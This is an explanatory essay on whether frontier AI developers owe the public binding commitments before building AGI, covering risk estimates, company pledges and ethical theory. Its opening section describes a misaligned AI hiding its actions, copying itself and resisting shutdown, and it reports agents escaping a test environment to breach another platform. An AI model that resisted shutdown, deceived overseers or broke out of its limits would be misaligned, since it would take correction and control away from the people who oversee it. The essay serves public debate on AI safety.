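# Whether AI developers owe other people a commitment to protect them before building advanced AI

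## Why the question arises

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. A number of the people who run these companies or do research in them believe that the result could kill everyone. They continue to build it, and nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether it accepts the risk. The dispute is over whether such developers owe the people at risk a commitment to protection, meaning a binding promise, made before building, not to proceed unless stated protections for other people's lives are in place. "Developer" here means a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) or a person who directs or does that work.

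AI software could kill people through the actions it takes, and many AI systems already act in the world as agents. In the loop that the computer scientist Cal Newport describes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, records the result and repeats. The technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend is called alignment. If a model far outstripped human experts and training had left it with a goal its makers did not intend, switching it off would stop it from reaching that goal. A capable enough system might therefore hide what it was doing, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown. It could then cripple infrastructure or develop a biological weapon, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even if nobody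 died, people might lose the power to correct the system or to decide their own future. Many researchers expect the danger to grow sharply if AI begins improving AI faster than its supervisors can follow. People could also use a very capable system to make weapons, without the system going rogue.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios's summary. But parts of such a loss of control have appeared on a small scale. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

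### What developers say about the danger

Heads of AI laboratories were among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (May 2023). The signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability or date for it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has given numbers more readily. By June 2025 he had put his p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, at 10 to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked him again on 17 September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Neither figure comes with a time span.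 Some people use p(doom) for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. "Really, really badly" could cover any of these, so Amodei did not say there was a one-in-four chance that everybody dies.

Other leaders have given similar estimates and been just as vague about timing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20% by June 2025. The next month he said that the outcome would most likely be good, and that if it were not he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Sundar Pichai of Google called himself an optimist but thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high"; he expects humanity to rally against the danger as it grows. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, as Bove reported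 in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

These statements had circulated among specialists for years before they reached a wider public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. In a thread on X, he wrote that the people who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* has the fullest account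 of the thread and of the interviews that followed, in which Coxon said that current models pose no risk of extinction and that he fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*).

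By the next day, two of his former colleagues had backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors. He wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly "in the next few years", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic responded that it builds models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

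Hubinger's is the only one of these estimates that gives a defined event, a probability and a deadline, so arguments will rely on it most. It does not quite confirm Coxon's claim, because its deadline is 2036 and Coxon's was 2030. Not everyone who builds AI shares the belief, and Coxon's own remark about OpenAI implies that many there do not. The record supports only the narrower claim that some senior developers sincerely think there is a substantial chance that their line of work will kill everyone, and have continued to do it.

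The newest statements, from November 2026, put more emphasis on the choices that developers and society can make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. With the right choices, he argues, the risk can become very small, and Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think that it was impossible to build safely. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Altman added in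 a post that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people it wants AI to be, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Both companies attached pledges to their statements, which need separate examination.

Amodei's objection to the dice comparison is fair against anyone who treats the 25% as fixed. But it makes the question of a commitment more pressing. If the odds were fixed, the only decision would be whether to take the risk. If they depend on what developers choose to do, the people at risk have an interest in those choices, and a developer has something definite to commit to.

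### Those who doubt the warning

The first complaint against Coxon was that he named no specific wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points out that he produced no emails or screenshots, identified no project that could be shut down, and gave no example of a leader who ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent, observed that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle on anyone, since he revealed nothing about the companies' practices that was not already public. These objections are reasons not to treat the thread as evidence of negligence at a particular company. They weaken the claim about what developers believe much less, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names.

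A company that describes its product as powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. Marketing may explain why a company tolerates such warnings, but it does not fit the people who have given most of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* records that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion. But Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, and he said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Christiano had published his estimate more than three years earlier.

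A more serious doubt is about the danger itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely" than a nuclear one. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he sees centralised control of AI as the bigger threat. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning. On the other side, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with current methods, told TVW that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts surveys gives "something like a 10% chance" of everyone dying. That is his paraphrase, and such surveys collect intuitions, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives a figure of 10 to 20% himself but says that anybody who offers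 such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

Two of the sceptical replies also criticise the developers. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the 2023 statement by arguing that other harms from AI were more urgent and that runaway AI was probably some way off. They added that if the industry leaders who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such systems. Newport doubts that agents driven by language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still condemns the developers. He argues that unsupervised agents with hacking tools can do great damage without being superintelligent, and that people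 who describe their product as a possible killer of billions should not be racing to make it. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is close to zero can therefore still strongly object to the conduct of developers who think it is 10%.

### The moral terms

Three kinds of moral theory recur in these arguments, and an invented case shows how they differ. A company wants to build a dam above a village of 1,000 people. Its engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the dam will burst and drown everyone in the village. The dam's electricity would power hospitals that would save the lives of 300 people elsewhere.

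Consequentialism holds that only the value of an act's outcomes makes it right or wrong. A consequentialist multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Here the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, and the expected gain is 300 lives if the hospitals' work survives a burst. On this view, other things equal, the company should build. The villagers' refusal matters only through its effects, such as the fear and distrust that overriding it would cause.

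Defenders of rights-based ethics do not think the sum settles the question. In their view, each villager's life counts toward the total but also limits what others may do to that villager. This report will use "respect for human lives" in that sense. They think the company may not expose the village to a likely flood for the sake of the 300 patients. It would need the villagers' agreement, or protections that make the danger very small. Defenders of this view have difficulty saying how small, since almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk.

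Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Contractualists compare complaints person by person instead of adding them up. A villager who faces a one-in-ten chance of drowning has a far stronger complaint than a householder who would like cheaper light, however many householders there are. But a patient who will certainly die without the hospital may have a complaint as strong as the villager's or stronger, and contractualists disagree about what to do in that case.

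All three rest on the difference between a duty not to harm and a duty to help. A driver has a duty not to run over a stranger, and a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has a duty to help if it takes only a modest sacrifice. Most people think the driver's duty is much stricter and cannot be met by doing good elsewhere. A surgeon who has saved five patients still may not kill a sixth. Consequentialists deny that the difference matters in itself, but for everyone else it affects the case for AI. Amodei, who began as a biologist, writes that he entered the field to speed up treatments for major diseases. Those treatments would count as help, while the chance of killing people who never agreed to the project counts as harm, and it is not obvious that the help can justify the harm.

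### Three questions to keep apart

Building AGI or superintelligence is dangerous, and whether it is wrong depends on how large the risk is, who bears it, and what would happen if a given developer stopped.

Whether a developer owes other people a commitment to protect them before it builds is a separate question from whether it may build at all. Someone may think the dam is permissible and still hold that the company owes the villagers a binding promise not to fill the reservoir until the wall has passed inspection. Others could think that no promise would make the dam acceptable, and that the company owes it to the villagers to abandon the plan.

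The lack of a commitment can also show how little a developer cares about other people, but this depends more on what the developer believes about the danger than on how large the danger is. Suppose LeCun is right and the danger is tiny. A developer who put it at 10% and went ahead without a commitment would still have shown that it was willing to take what it believed was a 10% chance of killing other people. A developer who sincerely shared LeCun's view could go ahead without a commitment and not show the same disregard, though we might still ask how carefully it had checked that view.

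## What a commitment to protect people would consist of

The dam company could tell the villagers many reassuring things without promising them anything. "We want this dam to be safe" states an aim. "We expect the wall to hold" is a forecast. "Our rule is to inspect the wall before filling the reservoir" describes a policy, which the company's board can change next month. If the state forbids filling a reservoir before an inspection, the company also has a legal duty to wait, even if it never speaks to the villagers. It makes a commitment only when it promises the villagers that it will wait for the inspection, which gives them a right to hold it to its word.

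A commitment differs from a plan mainly in who may change it. Someone who only plans to drive a friend to the airport can cancel if they find something better to do that evening. A promise rules that out as a reason to cancel, and only the friend can release the driver from it. Under a commitment to protect people, only the people at risk, or someone acting for them, could release a developer. The commitment need not be a contract, though a contract or statute could back it.

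Companies often mix commitments and aims in one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, in force from 8 July. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". One target was to become as good at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. So setting an aim can lead to results, but nobody outside Anthropic would have had a claim on the company if it had failed.

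Anthropic also says in the policy that it expects to keep preventing small groups from getting significant help with chemical or biological weapons, but it does not guarantee this. The chief executive and a designated safety officer can propose changes to any part of the framework, and the board can approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

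Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's argument that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has made its strongest commitments in its voluntary policy, which the law is less able to enforce.

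### Five features of a pledge

A developer that says "we will" may be stating an aim, a policy or a promise. People can judge how much to rely on a pledge by five features: whom it protects, what it forbids or requires, when it binds, who can release the developer from it, and what happens if the developer breaks it.

A commitment to protect people has to cover everyone whose life the developer puts at risk. A developer may owe its customers privacy and its investors honest accounts, but those duties don't help a farmer who has never used its products and would die in the same catastrophe.

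The commitment also has to rule something out, and a simple test is whether someone can describe an act that would break it. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague to pass this test, but a developer could pass it by promising not to train its next model until two named outside laboratories have tested the last one and published their findings.

When a commitment takes effect matters more for AI than for most products, because an AI system can act while its developer is still training or testing it. A car is dangerous only once someone drives it, so its maker can do the safety work before the sale. A pledge that took effect only at an AI system's public release would not have helped prevent July's breach of Hugging Face.

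Whoever judges whether a commitment's conditions are met has much of the power to release the developer from it. If a developer promises to stop when the danger becomes too great, and it alone decides when that is, it can avoid stopping without changing the promise.

There has to be a penalty for breaking the commitment, and someone has to be able to detect the breach. For ordinary harms, a court can award damages after the accident, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The penalty therefore has to apply when the developer skips a precaution, much as the police can charge a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone.

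### From good intentions to active protection

The weakest commitment a developer could make is not to intend harm. Hardly anyone at these companies wants to kill people, so nearly every developer could sincerely promise this and keep building as before. The promise would not rule out unintended deaths, like those of villagers drowned because of a dam whose engineers meant no harm.

A developer promises more if it undertakes not to proceed while the risk exceeds a stated limit. The limit must specify whether it applies to each model or to everything the company builds. Suppose a company promises to keep the chance of killing everyone below 1% for each model. If it builds ten models at that limit and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If five companies each apply the 1% limit to everything they ever build, the combined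 chance, again assuming independence, is still 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A limit per model can therefore allow a large total risk, and no single company's limit can cap the total risk from all companies. Since every estimate of the risk is a guess, a developer that wants to proceed can also choose a low one.

A developer that only has to keep risk under a limit can go ahead on thin evidence if its own estimate of the risk is low. It has less room to do this if it promises not to proceed until it has shown outsiders that the system is safe, because it then has to wait for better evidence. Drug companies are already held to this standard and may not sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts their trials. Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole AI industry. It thinks that once AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, a developer should make a strong case that its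 models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. That case should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence, and third parties should probably decide whether it is good enough.

Nobody yet knows what would count as showing that a superintelligence is safe, so a promise to show this before building one would, read strictly, amount to a ban for now. People who think the danger is large will see that as a reason to make the promise, while those who think it is small will object that a ban would delay medical advances by years.

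A developer could go further and promise to protect people against other developers' systems. It could publish its safety methods, fix weaknesses that hostile AI would exploit, or help a more careful rival finish first. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This promise is a duty to help, and it can conflict with the weaker promises. A developer that has promised to protect people from a reckless rival may conclude that it has to stay ahead of that rival, and so build a system it cannot yet show to be safe. Anyone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help will say that the promise to protect people against others must add to the weaker promises, not replace them. A consequentialist would let it replace them whenever that lowered the total risk.

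### Engineers and trustees

Some jobs already require people to protect strangers in this way. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If a client or employer overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life, the engineer must notify them and any other appropriate authority. The duty protects people other than the client, and the client cannot waive it. A licensed engineer who ignores it can lose their licence.

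An engineer who approved a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapse could not claim to hold public safety paramount, however much traffic the bridge would carry. Under the same duty, a researcher who shares Hubinger's estimate could not approve a superintelligence built with today's methods, and would have to warn people outside the company if managers went ahead. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have given such warnings. Anthropic promises to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

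The comparison between AI developers and bridge engineers is limited, partly because AI researchers generally need no licence, so no professional board can discipline them. Bridge engineers can also use tables of loads and materials to check whether a design is safe, and AI developers have nothing comparable. But the lack of tables does little to excuse AI developers, since an engineer who could not calculate whether a bridge would stand would not be free to open it.

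A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, controls what belongs to another person and must use that control for that person's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to profit at the beneficiary's expense, or to act under a conflict of interest unless the beneficiary knows about it and agrees. A court can make a disloyal trustee hand over the gains.

A duty of loyalty is different from a duty to protect public safety. The duty to protect public safety doesn't limit how much an engineer may earn from a safe bridge. Loyalty allows a trustee to put the fund at some risk for the beneficiaries' sake, though a separate duty of care limits how much. A developer could therefore gamble with humanity and still be loyal to it, if it honestly thought the gamble was in humanity's interest and didn't let its own profit influence the decision, but it could hardly make the same gamble while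 holding safety paramount.

OpenAI states in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promises to "minimize" conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit, which is less than a trustee owes. Humanity is also an awkward beneficiary, because it cannot give instructions or agree to a conflict of interest. The nearest thing to an enforcer is a state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, about the company's restructuring, quotes a message from before its founding that proposed a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world.

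A developer that could change its commitment to protect people alone would owe them little, just as a trustee who could rewrite the terms of a trust alone would owe its beneficiaries little. OpenAI has changed its mission several times. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that it removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. OpenAI now has shareholders as well, and Latsonas (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, asks whether it can save both them and humanity.

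### What companies have pledged so far

In its boldest promise, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would give up a great deal by keeping this promise, and doing so would prevent a rush to finish first. But OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it names no consequence if it continues to compete. It also sets no limit on the risk from its own systems, so it could keep the promise and still build AGI at any level of danger, as long as no careful rival was about to build it first.

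OpenAI may already have abandoned its Charter's clause about stepping aside for a rival. The principles it published in April 2026 omit the clause, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. People at risk cannot tell which document applies, and OpenAI did not need anyone's agreement to create that uncertainty.

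In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the Biden White House on voluntary commitments about testing AI and sharing information. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for holding them to account. Anthropic went further that September with the first version of its scaling policy, which tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these were the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If its safeguards fell behind, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). By its later account, Anthropic took on this duty regardless of whether other developers did the same, although it had reserved the right to loosen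 the rules in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic could always amend the policy, and often did. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) listed small lapses, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Two months later it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to withstand. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. For example, it had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. But Anthropic itself decided whether to relax the rules it had to follow.

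Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a similar pledge together at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. Because rivals signed together, a company that stopped would have had some reason to expect the others to stop too. But each company set its own thresholds and assessed its own models against them.

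On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry standard unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only if it has, or in one case is about to have, a "highly capable" model. It uses that term only for AI that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

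If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until it matches their precautions. Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, or if it cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are. People would most need the promise in these cases. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet had to decide whether to pause and leave the field to less careful rivals, but that this choice looked likely enough to prepare for.

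When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must acknowledge in it any significant risk from its models, even if rivals' models pose much the same risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. An outside reviewer must examine the report when it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. All these rules require Anthropic to explain itself but leave it free to proceed. In April it made explicit that it may also pause in cases the policy does not mention, but it did not commit to doing so.

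Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety commitments. Anthropic can answer that it had always called the policy a living document. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant granted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. A critic replied that employees had told him this on more than a dozen occasions and had urged him to hold the company to it. Whether staff can make promises for a company in conversation is debatable, but if Anthropic's employees invited others to rely on the pledge, the company owes those who did more than a reminder that the policy could be amended.

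The next round of pledges followed Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match it, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports.

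The evaluators' terms are fairly strong. They would have desks, badges, company computers and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, although it could remove sensitive information. It could not cut a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators could therefore catch a company that did not follow its stated practices. But as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes, letting others check what a company does is different from slowing down. Evaluators can report that a company has broken a limit only if the company has set one.

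Amodei's essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI employees. Employees who sign a letter cannot bind their company, because they do not decide what it trains, but they can make commitments of their own, for example to refuse to work on a model that fails a stated test. If enough senior researchers made such a promise, it might restrain a company more than the company's own policy does, since the board could not amend the promise.

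On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, in which the companies describe these controls as critical to "a safe future for everyone". The controls cover how a company watches its models and fixes problems, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stop. Business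 Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy in November, just before it went public. It matters which part, because the promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Also in November, the second part of Amodei's essay set out principles for a law and described steps Anthropic had taken towards following them voluntarily, which it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, these steps are good conduct but not a commitment. Altman and Brockman proposed a cap on how far AI may outstrip people, which is more definite than a ban on unacceptable risk. To turn the proposal into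 a commitment, OpenAI would have to say how it will measure the gap, who will measure it, and what OpenAI will give up if the gap exceeds the cap.

| Pledge | Whom it protects | What it requires | When it binds | Who can release the developer | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Charter clause on rivals (2018) | All humanity | Stop competing and help the rival | When a careful rival is close to AGI and ahead | OpenAI | No stated consequence |
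| Anthropic: scaling policy before version 3.0 (2023 to February 2026) | The public | Pause until safeguards catch up | When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability | Anthropic, by amending the policy | No outside penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The public | Do not develop or deploy above the risk threshold | When safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Each company, which sets its own threshold | No outside penalty |
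| Anthropic: scaling policy, version 3.4 (2026) | The public | Publish Risk Reports; delay in limited cases | Reports now; delay only for highly capable models | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Internal inquiry; roughly yearly outside check of procedure |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators (2026) | The public | Give outsiders staff-like access | From September 2026 | Anthropic | Evaluators can publish what they find |
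| White House Accord (2026) | Americans and the world | Controls, internal checks, outside audit, board committee | During training and deployment | Each company | No legal penalty |

All six pledges are meant to benefit the public, but the company can release itself from any of them. A company could fix this by giving an outside body a veto over changes to its policy, or by signing a contract under which it forfeits a large deposit if it trains a model before the evaluators approve. Better wording would not be enough. Legislators could bind every company at once. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if they find the risk unacceptable. How much such a law protected people would depend on its details. In October, Calvin complained that a draft bill from Anthropic set an enormously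 high bar for the government to block a system.

### Why companies want their pledges flexible

Anthropic defends the February 2026 change by arguing that people's safety depends on all developers together. In its view, if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

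Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful developer's system would carry a 5% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's system 20%, and that the first system finished determines the outcome. If the careful developer has promised to stop at any risk above 1%, keeping the promise lets the rival finish first and raises everyone's risk from 5% to 20%. The people it made the promise to would be better off releasing the developer from it. This argument is more respectable than an appeal to lost revenue because it rests on the interests of the people at risk, but it depends on the developer being right that it is the careful one.

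In this defence, Anthropic also accepts that it may go ahead with models it considers significantly dangerous in absolute terms, which its old pledge was meant to prevent, and that no promise it makes alone can now assure anyone of safety. The comparison with rivals also sets no upper limit on risk, since a developer whose system carried a 60% risk could use it to justify going ahead if a rival's system carried 80%. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible. That is consistent with the argument, because a careful developer that can do no better than a careless one protects nobody by finishing first. But he names no lower level of risk at which Anthropic would stop regardless of what its rivals did.

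A developer can also address the worry about rivals by promising to stop as soon as named rivals agree to stop and inspectors can check them all. If the rivals refuse, the developer has given up nothing. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is an attempt at this, but Anthropic itself judges whether the rivals are careful. It could let the embedded evaluators make that judgement without slowing its development.

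A company that delays on its own does not always lose its lead. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, while it improved its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and Mathur reports that he considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic was able to wait that long by choice, it could have promised beforehand to wait at least that long for the work to be done.

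## Exposing people to a risk of death

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a canal when the bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper.

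Häggström lists three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI system kills everyone. The possible benefits and harms of AI are both far larger, since a useful model does more good than saving five minutes and a disaster would kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver asks his passengers first, while Altman asked few or none of the people whose lives he might risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

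Not knowing the odds seems to call for more care when lives are at stake. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but he would still refuse to let someone aim it at his head and pull the trigger. Whether people consent to a risk is a separate problem that needs its own discussion.

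The difference in stakes supports Häggström less clearly. If everyone in the taxi has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each person's expected life by 0.4 years, or about 146 days. Accepting that to gain five minutes is a bad trade under any plausible moral theory. But an AI system that cured major diseases could add decades to people's lives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared taking the risk to performing dangerous surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. The taxi case therefore shows that a developer needs a very good reason to impose a 1% risk of death, but it doesn't show whether developers have one.

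In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a case with a larger benefit. Tom, an amateur chemist, does experiments in his flat. He tells Torres that the latest one might help cure cancer but, by his own calculations, has a reasonable chance of causing an explosion that levels the building. Torres calls the police, who search the flat, confiscate the equipment and take Tom in for questioning.

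Torres doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but the argument does not depend on whether it will. Tom may be lying or deluded, but his neighbours have reason to call the police as soon as he tells them what he thinks he is doing. Torres concludes that AI companies must either show immediately that their systems are completely safe or stop building them.

This goes further than the story supports. Tom's statement justifies an investigation, and the police take his equipment only after they investigate. People also don't require a neighbour's gas cooker to be "completely safe". But the case fits AI better than the taxi case does in one respect, because Tom's neighbours, unlike taxi passengers, didn't choose to take the risk. Tom could move his work to a remote laboratory where an explosion would kill nobody else. A developer of superintelligence has no such place, so it has to justify the risk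 to other people or give up the project.

Philosophers call what Tom does "risk imposition", exposing others to a chance of harm by one's own act. Motorists and people who heat their houses with coal do it too. Moral theories have to distinguish Tom from the motorist, and they do so in different ways.

### Adding up expected deaths

A consequentialist would do the same kind of sum for AI as for the dam. Häggström calculates that if a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. The sum also has to include the benefits. If a model with this risk could be expected to save 10,000 lives, the expected result would still be a net saving of lives. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, and the expected benefits would have to be large enough to outweigh them.

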